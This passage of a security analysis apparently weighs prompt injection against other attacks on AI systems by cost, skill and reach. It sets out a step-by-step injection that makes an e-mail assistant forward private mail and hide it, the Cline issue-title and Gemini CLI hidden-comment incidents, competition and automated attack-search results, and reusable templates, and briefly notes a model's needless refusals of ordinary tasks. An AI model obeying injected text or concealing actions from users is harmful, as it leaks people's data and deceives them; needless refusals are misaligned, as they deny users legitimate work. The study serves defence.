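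David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit what the model can do when it happens.

### An injection in the e-mail service

An indirect injection against the hypothetical e-mail assistant would go like this:

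1. The attacker e-mails a customer. The message includes an instruction for the assistant, presented as a routine step in handling the customer's mail.
2. The customer asks for a summary of the morning's messages. The software puts the system prompt and this request in the context and runs the model.
3. The model outputs a request to fetch the messages. The software fetches them and adds their text to the context, including the attacker's instruction.
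4. The software runs the model again. If the model follows the instruction, it outputs a request to forward private mail to an outside address.
5. The software checks that the request is valid and that the assistant is allowed to forward mail. Both are true, so it sends the mail.
6. The model writes the summary. If the summary doesn't mention the forwarded mail, the customer has no reason to look further.

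The attacker needs an e-mail account and the time to write a message, while the company pays for running the model. The attack fails if the spam filter catches the message, the customer never asks for a summary, the model does not follow the instruction, or the software requires the customer's approval before forwarding.

David C recommends putting the main safeguards at the fifth step, in ordinary software that limits what the model can do. One rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant that had just read a stranger's e-mail could not forward the customer's mail. The rule also makes the assistant less useful, since reading strangers' e-mails is a large part of its job.

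### A hijacked coding agent

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool developed on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a fault. On 21 December 2025 Cline's maintainers added an AI agent to sort these issues. According to Willison (2026), the agent could run commands and write files, and its prompt included the title of each new issue. An attacker could therefore make the agent run a command of their choice by putting instructions in a title.

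Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) reported that any GitHub user could exploit the flaw until 9 February 2026. Eight days later, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says this version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, but delivered no malicious code. Cline replaced it after about eight hours.

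According to the AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* entry, an unknown actor "reportedly" used the injection, followed by an attack on a cache in GitHub's automated build system, to get the publishing credentials. If so, the injection took only a free account and an issue title, but the next step required knowledge of how the build system works. The attacker could then run code on the computer of anyone who installed the new version.

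### People attacking agents for prizes

The security company Gray Swan AI has run two large public competitions in which people tried to hijack agents in simulated settings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the first, held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the second. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the totals in these papers.

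| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attacks allowed | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts per success | About 29 | About 31 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

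The prize money shows roughly what it cost the sponsors to have people find working attacks. It isn't a wage, since many participants presumably won little or nothing. Participants also didn't have to pay to run the models.

The tasks differed between the two years, so agents may have improved even though the number of attempts per success was similar. In 2025, an attack succeeded if it made the agent break any of its rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records to the person typing. In 2026, only indirect injections counted, and in most scenarios the agent had to carry out a specified harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer.

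The 2025 competition also reported that indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. A session could include several attempts, so these rates can't be compared with the 2026 rates, which are per attempt.

For five of the models in the 2026 competition, all since superseded, the success rates work out at these numbers of attempts per success:

| Model | Success rate | Attempts per success |
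|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 12 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 200 |

An attacker who doesn't care about concealment needs fewer attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it about 53% of the time when it did so. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the action in 23.7% of successful attempts, so it must have carried it out in about 2% of all attempts.

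These averages apply to an attacker who will accept success in any scenario. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, but broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. An attacker with a goal from one of the other 24 scenarios could have made far more than 200 attempts against Opus without success.

Finding an attack is also much harder than reusing one. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, or one to three attempts per success. Attacks found on weaker models worked less well on stronger ones, and none of those that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus.

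One participant produced 63 successful, nearly identical attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. In each, the participant told the agent that it was in a simulation and presented the attack's instructions as the simulation's controls. Once someone has found such a template, other attackers only have to fill in their own goal.

### The price of an automated search

Chen and colleagues measured the cost of having a program find the injections. They used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for agents. Each case pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal, and the attack succeeds if the agent uses a tool as the attacker wants.

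One language model writes up to eight candidate injections at a time. The program puts each candidate in the material the agent will read and runs the agent's whole task. A second model scores how close the candidate came to working, and the program keeps the best ones as examples for the first model to use in the next round. The search ends when a candidate succeeds or after 800 candidates. Each candidate counts as one query, although the agent may run its model several times to complete the task.

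The published cost averages cover only successful searches. The formula from the section on measuring cost adds the failures, if every failed search used all 800 queries at the same average price as the successful ones. For GPT-5.5:

1. The search broke 9 of the 80 cases and failed on 71.
2. Successful searches cost $8.64 for 164 queries on average, or about 5.3 cents per query.
3. A failed search would therefore cost about 800 × $0.053 = $42.
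4. There were 71 / 9 = 7.9 failures for each success, which adds about $332.
5. The total is $332 + $8.64, or about $340 per success.

In the table, the last two columns are estimates made in this way, and the others are measurements.

| Target | Cases broken | Mean queries per successful search | Mean cost of a successful search | Cost of a failed search | Cost per success, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
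| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 65 of 80 | 26 | $0.88 | $27 | $7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 of 80 | 70 | $2.68 | $31 | $6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign training | 63 of 80 | 109 | $5.92 | $43 | $18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 80 | 164 | $8.64 | $42 | $340 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO training | 7 of 80 | 227 | $34.90 | $123 | $1,300 |

GPT-5.5 is about three times as expensive to attack as Gemini 3.1 Pro if only successful searches are counted, and more than 50 times as expensive if failed searches are included.

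The last row is the least certain. With only seven successes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 3.6% to 17.2%, which puts the cost per success between about $630 and $3,300. The estimate may also be too low because it assumes that the price per query is constant. A query cost about 3 cents against undefended Qwen and 15 cents against the hardened version, where searches took longer, so each query in a full search of 800 might cost even more.

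Stopping early makes the attack much cheaper. Five of the nine successful searches against GPT-5.5 took 29 queries or fewer. An attacker who stopped every search after 29 queries would spend at most $122, or about $24 per success instead of $340.

The attacker can also use cheaper models. Chen and colleagues originally used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the injections in their search. They have since released a version that uses models from MiniMax and DeepSeek and costs less than $200 for all 80 cases, even if every search fails. If this version also broke seven cases on the hardened model, each success would cost less than $29.

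#### How the hardened model was trained

For a model that was immune to injection, adding one to the input would make no difference. If x is the clean input and x′ is the same input with an injection, then for every possible answer y,

P(y | x′) = P(y | x).

Chen and colleagues train the new model to behave on x′ as the original model behaves on x. The older Meta-SecAlign method keeps the new model close to the original's behaviour on x′, but the original often obeys the injection, so the training partly preserves the fault it is supposed to remove. Chen and colleagues also trained on stronger attacks, each the best of 240 attempts.

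A developer can make attacks far more expensive for a modest one-off cost. Training the hardened Qwen took seven hours on eight graphics processors, or about $110 at the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier. The training reused injections from a longer run on a smaller model. That run would cost about $580 at the same rate, plus fees for the models that wrote and judged the injections. The hardened model completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 89.7% for the original.

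The attacks that still worked relied more on deception than on commands, often presenting the unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. In a separate test, the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks, which would make those attacks harder to notice.

### What the attacker's tools cost

Some attackers prepare in advance so that each search takes less work. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, which tests attacks on several models and saves what worked as a library of strategies. For each new target, it picks the three most relevant strategies and makes up to ten attempts.

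The preparation cost about $20 in fees for the practice targets and $127 for the model that ran the attack, or about $147 in total. A flat-rate subscription to Claude Code covered the $127. If an attacker used the library against 1,000 targets, the preparation would add about 15 cents to the cost of attacking each one.

Wang and colleagues tested PIMiner on scenarios from the 2026 competition and on AgentDojo. The table gives the share of cases it broke within ten attempts.

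| Target | Competition scenarios (21) | AgentDojo cases (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8% | 3.3% |

PIMiner's first attempt against Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 28.6% of the competition scenarios, while people succeeded in 1.0% of all their attempts. The comparison somewhat favors PIMiner, because it had practised on that model and on other scenarios from the same competition. Each percentage in the table for Claude Opus 4.5 represents a single success.

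Other automated attackers use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights of an attacking model according to its results. Wang and colleagues estimate that this typically takes about 10,000 queries to the target, which can cost more than $100 for a model such as GPT-5. The trained attacker often works poorly on other models. OpenAI's internal attacker, GPT-Red, avoids that problem by training against many models, but it needs about as much computing as fine-tuning a leading model.

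Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI, which needs no preparation. For each case, it writes an injection using each of the 132 methods in a published list, then rewrites those that fail. They compared it with PIMiner and with Climbing the Hill, a reinforcement-learning attacker, on 949 AgentDojo cases. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model running on their own machines. The last column gives the estimated cost at $2 per processor-hour, including failed attempts and preparation.

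| Attacker | Most attempts per case | Cases broken | Processor-hours | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, one pass through the list | 133 | 24.4% | 29 | $0.25 |
| Climbing the Hill | 100 | 87.4% | At least 141 | At least $0.34 |
| AutoPI, with rewriting | 529 | 42.9% | 96 | $0.47 |
| PIMiner | 100 | 65.4% | Over 220 | Over $0.71 |

AutoPI uses by far the least computing time per attempt, at 0.6 processor-seconds compared with 14.5 for PIMiner and at least 4.7 for Climbing the Hill. Its advantage per success is much smaller because it needs many more attempts. Climbing the Hill uses less computing time per success than the longer version of AutoPI, even with an estimated 78 hours of training included. The true cost of that training is unknown and may be much higher, because its developers trained the released version against paid commercial models.

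Chen and colleagues report that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse to help build prompt injection attacks, while some Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models still help. Attackers may therefore be unable to use the strongest models to write injections, but they have inexpensive alternatives.

### Results for newer models

Damianakis and Psounis also attacked Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of Anthropic's current models, on 97 AgentDojo cases. A ready-made template that comes with AgentDojo succeeded on four of them on the first attempt. AutoPI then made up to 529 attempts on each case, roughly 48,000 further attempts in all, and succeeded on only two more. Against a model this resistant, an attacker who will accept any victim does much better by trying each one once than by attacking the same one repeatedly.

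Chen and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.0 and GPT-5.5 with 1,838 injections from another collection, DTaP, without adapting them to either model. The injections succeeded 2.2% of the time against Opus and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. Opus had also become more cautious about legitimate requests. In a third set of tests, it completed 70.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and Chen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to needless refusals.

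Testing a model on a fixed set of injections can make it look safer than it is, because a developer can train a model to resist known attacks without making it resist new ones. Anthropic and Google both replay attacks from the 2026 competition when they test new models. An Anthropic system card (a developer's safety report on a model) warns that such fixed sets "can provide a false sense of security".

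Even an adaptive search can miss a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which a general search succeeded in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. A search restricted to one technique, inserting text that imitates a new turn in the conversation, succeeded in 64%. A cost estimate based on the general search would therefore have been too high for an attacker who knew to use that technique.

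### What the tests give the attacker

A stranger would find most of these attacks harder than the researchers did. The tests provide four things that a stranger usually lacks:

- **Knowledge of the task.** The attacker in Chen and colleagues' tests knows the user's request and the other material the agent will read. In the 2026 competition, participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The sender of an e-mail would have to guess what the customer will ask the assistant.
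- **Certain delivery.** The researchers put the injection where the agent will read it. A real message may end up in the junk folder or stay unread.
- **Feedback.** The attacker learns after each attempt whether it worked, and in most of the tests also sees what the agent did. A stranger may see nothing unless the attack succeeds.
- **Free retries.** The agent starts afresh each time, and nobody investigates the failures. David C advises operators to log failed tool calls, because an attacker who is still refining an injection may leave a trail of them.

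Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Damianakis and Psounis say their figures are not estimates of the risk in real use or upper limits on what other kinds of attacker could achieve.

A stranger can make up for some of these disadvantages by practising. Wang and colleagues point out that many agents are open source, so an attacker can run a copy and watch how it responds to each attempt. The e-mail company's assistant isn't open source, but an attacker could open an account and send test messages to it. This gives the attacker feedback and free retries, but not knowledge of a particular customer's inbox.

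In other ways, the tests make the attack harder than it would be in practice. The input to Chen and colleagues' hardened model marks which text is untrusted, a signal that a real agent may not have. The researchers also pay for every run of the target, while in a real attack the victim pays. And a real attacker can send one e-mail to each of 200 customers instead of making 200 attempts on one mailbox, where somebody might notice them.

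## Is prompt injection the cheapest and most accessible of the five?

Prompt injection probably requires the least from someone who has never attacked an AI system before, though manual evasion requires little more. But an attempt may fail, and even a successful one may earn the attacker nothing. Searches of GitHub and the public web in 2026 found few malicious injections.

### The argument

Different writers supply different parts of the case for prompt injection:

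1. It takes ordinary language and no training in machine learning. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, concluded that even "low-aptitude" attackers could easily exploit GPT-3.
2. It needs only a place that the model reads. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, point out that coding agents on GitHub read text that anyone with an account can write.
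3. One text can reach many victims. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a study of AI agents that trade shares, put the cost of each extra victim at zero, because many agents read the same news.
4. The effect is immediate, and with agents it can be an action. Google argues that AI systems have become more valuable targets as they have become more capable.
5. Nobody has a complete fix. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this isn't a problem you "solve" and move on from.

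If all five claims are true, prompt injection is easy. Showing that it is the easiest of the five attacks also requires showing that the other four lack some of these advantages.

### The five attacks side by side

The table brings together figures from the earlier sections. Several of the amounts are estimates.

| Attack | Money | Skill | Access | Waiting time | Feedback | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
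| Evasion | Nothing by hand; about $0.40 per success in Liu and colleagues' label-only search; $6,480 to force a chosen label in Ilyas and colleagues' | Knowledge of the target; programming for a search | Control of one input | Seconds to hours | After each query, if the service answers | One decision per input |
| Poisoning | $2 to write the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' test; $60 a year for the domains Carlini and colleagues priced | Little to write the text; more to get it past filters | A way into the training data | A week for a filter with weekly retraining; a year or more for a large model | Usually none until release | Everyone who uses the model |
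| Extraction | Under $300 in *Can't Hide Behind the API*; $8 million to $23 million for Alibaba, from Anthropic's count | Training models | One account, or thousands | Days to months | Every answer | One model |
| Inference attack | About $0.10 per random passage for Nasr and colleagues; $420 to $22,000 for Hayes and colleagues' comparison models | Little for famous text; expertise for membership tests | An account; for membership, also token probabilities and similar data | Hours, or longer with models to train | Text appears at once; membership stays uncertain | People and works in the training data |
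| Prompt injection | Nothing to send; $6 to $1,300 per success in Chen and colleagues' search | Plain writing; more against a hardened model | A place to put text | Until an agent reads it | Often none | Every agent that reads the text |

The money column can't settle the question, because the amounts pay for different things. Prompt injection clearly takes less waiting than most poisoning and less skill than extraction or membership tests. Its advantage over hand-made evasion is much smaller. In the e-mail service, the spammer and the sender of an injected message both need an e-mail account and some time to write, and both can practise on accounts of their own. The main difference is that the sender of the injection may obtain private mail, whereas the spammer only gets one advertisement into an inbox.

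### How much skill does it take?

Perez and Ribeiro tested direct injections, short commands to disregard the application's instructions, on 35 sample prompts from OpenAI's website. With their main settings, the strongest GPT-3 model they tested printed a sentence of their choice 58.6% of the time. With their best wording, it printed the application's instructions 23.6% of the time. The smallest model was harder to hijack, printing the chosen sentence only 13.8% of the time.

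Simple injected commands work less well now. A ready-made template succeeded in only four of 97 cases against Claude Haiku 5.5. Wang and Saxena found that injected instructions changed a trading agent's decision only 14% of the time, even when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024.

An attacker may need a different kind of skill when a plain command fails. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which Microsoft's red team first used injections in a less common language to learn the names of a product's internal functions. The team then used a second injection to generate a script that called those functions, and ran it to get private user data. They wrote the injections by hand, without any mathematics, but they had to understand how the parts of the product worked together.

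#### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The red team's second lesson is that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better. The team notes that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on internet forums much more widely than the strings that gradient searches produce.

Bullwinkel and colleagues build their lesson on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). They add that real attackers "prompt engineer" instead, but the original evidence is about evasion. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They also found tricks known for decades in the phishing pages described earlier.

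Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners may have needed fewer queries because they put in more time, which a query count doesn't measure. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

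In a talk on the paper, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." They were right to be cautious, because an altered web page doesn't show how its author found the alteration, and many victims never report an attack.

Even if the claim is true, it gives prompt injection no advantage over evasion by hand. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the view that the most practical attacks on network intrusion detectors are changes to the traffic made without querying the model or knowing anything about it. Recovering memorised text can be equally simple. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued a famous book when given its opening, without a jailbreak.

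A supporter of the argument could reply that buying a famous book is cheaper than extracting it, and that blind changes still take knowledge of network traffic. The first reply concerns the value of the result and doesn't make the attack harder. The second is stronger, because everyone can write an e-mail but few people know what a normal network connection looks like, though it doesn't apply to someone who evades detection by blurring a logo or wearing a wig.

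#### AI agents as attackers

AI agents reduce the skill that every attack requires. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a product of their security company, Dreadnode. The user states a goal in plain English, and an agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, runs them and reports the results.

In a test on Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in 2025, the agent carried out 674 jailbreak attacks in about three hours, and the user wrote no code. Dreadnode gives an overall success rate of 85%, but it counts only 59.5% of the attacks as full jailbreaks and 3% as partial ones, so the 85% looks too high. The company didn't compare the agent's choices with those of human experts.

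The same product can also run evasion attacks on image classifiers. Searching for an adversarial example used to require programming, but with such a tool, describing the goal may be enough. This weakens the claim that prompt injection is unusual in needing no technical skill.

But an agent can't provide every kind of access. It can write poisoned documents in minutes, but it can't make a developer collect them or release the finished model sooner. As agents make skill easier to obtain, access and waiting time account for more of the difference between attacks, and prompt injection requires relatively little of either. Google expects agents to reduce the cost of injection too.

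Injected text can also mislead attackers' own agents. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports on deceptive prompts that defenders plant to lead attacking agents to decoys and dead ends. In tests, the prompts reduced successful attacks by up to 91% and made each success up to 23 times as expensive.

### Access without feedback

In July 2026 somebody filed an apparently ordinary bug report for Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool. Nakibly and Babo found a comment in it that GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives in full. It contained instructions for the agent that looks for duplicate reports to copy a secret access token to a place from which it could leak. The attacker needed only a GitHub account to get these instructions to an agent with access to the token.

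However, a stranger usually attacks blind. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) points out that the attacker controls the planted content but not whether or when an agent reads it.

Attackers can make up for some of this by studying the target. About one in five of the GitHub attacks named the agent's real tools or output fields, which Nakibly and Babo take as evidence that the attacker had read the project's workflow. Open-source projects publish their workflow files, but the hypothetical e-mail company doesn't, so the objection is stronger there.

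Evasion can also be blind. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block attacks that rely on many queries, and the system doesn't return its final decision immediately. Spammers testing their messages therefore learn much less than researchers do in a laboratory.

Prompt injection also leaves evidence. A comment hidden in a bug report remains in the report's raw text, next to the name of the account that posted it. But a new account is free, so an attacker who hides their identity may lose only the account if caught. Being caught has worse consequences for an attacker who has to use a real name, as a job applicant does.

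Poisoning can look as cheap as prompt injection, but the poisoner usually has to wait for a developer to train a model on the poisoned data. This wait is less of an obstacle with systems that learn from their users, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did.

### One text, many victims

An attacker can post the same text in many places or wait for many agents to read one copy. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections it identified on the web. One of these templates appeared on 1,018 hosts.

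Most injections that reached a model in tests by Khodayari and colleagues failed. They gave injections from the web to 13 models in 5,200 trials. Models complied at most 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure. At these rates, an attacker would need about 12 readings per success in the best case, and 90 to 500 with structured pages. If a page has thousands of automated readers, even the lowest rate would produce some victims at no extra cost.

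The attacker may still have to adapt the text to each target. When Wang and Saxena showed trading agents a false report about one company, the report changed the agents' decisions about a different company's shares only 7% of the time.

Other attacks can also reach many people. A poisoned model exposes everyone who uses it, and a spammer who disguises a message well enough to pass a filter can send it to a million addresses. Prompt injection is unusual because it combines wide reach with quick results and the chance to make software act for the attacker.

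### Is the real flaw in the permissions?

Some security practitioners think people blame prompt injection for ordinary software mistakes. A post on the blog chasepd gives the hypothetical example of a car dealer's assistant that agrees to sell a car for $1 and sends that price to the dealer's ordering system, which accepts it. The ordering system should have looked up the price itself, and a customer might have sent it the same false price without using the assistant. Similarly, if an assistant reveals another customer's data, the developer should have given it only the permissions of the customer it was serving.

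This argument is persuasive for direct injection, where the attacker is the user, and all four of the blog's main examples are of this kind. It is less persuasive for indirect injection. An assistant that forwards a customer's mail is using that customer's own permissions, so a check on what the customer may do will not stop it. The chasepd blog concedes that the danger is real when a powerful AI system, such as a coding tool or AI browser, acts out of its user's sight. It recommends requiring the user's approval before the system uses a tool.

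The permissions view affects the cost comparison even where it doesn't explain the whole problem. If the operator removes an agent's ability to send mail, no wording can make it send any, so that attack is impossible however much the attacker spends. The operator can do this without waiting for a better model, but the agent becomes less useful.

### No complete fix, but higher prices

Willison (2025) discusses *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper on how adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. More recent results also suggest that the weakness is hard to remove. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026, and traces all four attacks to the same flaw. One target was Claude for Chrome, which works in a web browser.

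Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on a larger number of known injections left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack many times.

But an incomplete defence can still make an attack expensive. Hardening one open model raised the estimated cost of a successful attack from about $7 to $1,300. In Nakibly and Babo's tests, deleting hidden comments before the model read the text stopped every GitHub attack they had collected. An attacker who knew about that filter could put the instructions in visible text, but people might notice them there.

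Evasion and extraction also lack a complete fix, so this doesn't set prompt injection apart. Adversarial training only reduces evasion, and a company that sells a model's answers can't fully prevent customers from using them to copy the model. To support the argument, prompt injection must stay cheap after defenders have done what they can. It does against weakly protected agents, but much less so against the best-defended ones.

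### Price and profit

Wang and Saxena show in their study of trading agents that a cheap attack may earn little. They built a simple agent on GPT-4o-mini that reads market data and news and decides whether to buy, sell or hold a share. The attacker could only post text in public. Creating a false news item cost less than a cent, and posting it cost almost nothing.

In tests, the agent made roughly 10,000 decisions about 15 US shares. False information changed its decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for injected instructions. Two false reports about company executives changed the decision on all 15 shares every time. Newer models were vulnerable too, and some were easier to fool than GPT-4o-mini. Five of the strongest attacks changed GPT-5's decisions 45% of the time.

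A false report that contains no instructions isn't prompt injection, because the agent is still doing its assigned task, but with bad evidence. It requires the same access as prompt injection, and here it worked more than four times as often. For someone who only wants to influence a decision, a false report may therefore take less effort than injected instructions.

Wang and Saxena then simulated two months of trading with accounts that held $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A single false report made the agent trade about $16,000 worth of shares. The average effect on the victim's account was only $30 after false good news and $125 after false bad news. Both were apparently gains, and none of this money went to the attacker. Ordinary market movements affected the account more than the forced trade did.

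To profit, the attacker would have to trade before the agents did, then benefit when their orders moved the price. Wang and Saxena estimate that this could earn around $10 per agent, with a rough range of $5 to $20 for a thinly traded share. At $10 each, earning $10,000 would take 1,000 agents that read the false report and reacted to it. The post costs almost nothing, but to profit from it the attacker would also need a brokerage account, money to invest and a willingness to break the rules on market manipulation.

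Other injections may bring a larger return. A stolen publishing token, as in the Cline case, can give an attacker access to many computers. The return depends on what the hijacked agent can reach and what the attacker can do with that access, and the cost of writing the text reflects neither.

### What attackers do in practice

Several groups have searched for prompt injections outside the laboratory. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for text that job applicants had hidden in their résumés. Two of the four searches below rely on a company's own data or staff, and a third has a lead author at a security vendor.

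| Search | Company involved | Material searched | What they found | How often models complied in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakibly and Babo | Radware, a security vendor | 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | 2,281 hidden texts aimed at AI, including 43 attacks | 19% for one small model |
| Khodayari and colleagues | None | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus results from two search services | 15,387 injections | At most 8% |
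| Zhang and colleagues | hireEZ, a recruitment software company | 196,682 résumés | Hidden text in about 1% | Not tested |
| Google | Google | Monthly archives of the public web | 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025 | Not tested |

Most of these texts are not attacks in the ordinary sense. Two-thirds of the hidden texts on GitHub came from projects coordinating their own agents, and only about one in 3.3 million of the GitHub items was an attack. On the web, site operators had placed about four-fifths of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' main source. Many of these operators were trying to keep AI systems from using their content or to detect automated visitors.

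More than 90% of the hidden texts in the résumés contained no instructions, only material such as extra skills for the software to find. Fewer than about 200 of the nearly 200,000 résumés therefore had hidden instructions. Zhang and colleagues count both kinds of hidden text as prompt injection, but text without instructions is closer to the false reports in the trading study.

Google found little sophistication in the malicious injections on the web. Many seemed to be pranks or experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published. It reports the 32% rise without giving the number of cases, so the increase could have started from a very low level.

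These searches miss some attacks. Nakibly and Babo looked only for text that GitHub hides from human readers, so they would not have counted the Cline injection, which was in the visible title of an issue. Google's archive leaves out most social media, and none of the four searches covered private e-mail.

News reports describe more deliberate crime. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security vendor Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect injection against agents. Such tools would let less skilled people carry out attacks that now take some research.

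Industry surveys are less informative about attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues recall a 2022 seminar that opened with the results of a large survey of machine-learning practitioners, who apparently didn't see most of the attacks in academic papers as a problem. Several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". This shows what defenders worried about before most of them used language models.

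The older attacks still seem common, judging by the attempts to fool ID.me and the campaigns to copy Claude. Those counts aren't directly comparable with 43 attacks on GitHub, but they give no sign that attackers have moved to prompt injection because it is cheap. Google's explanation is that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that until recently a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably. It expects injections to grow in number and sophistication as agents become able to do more.
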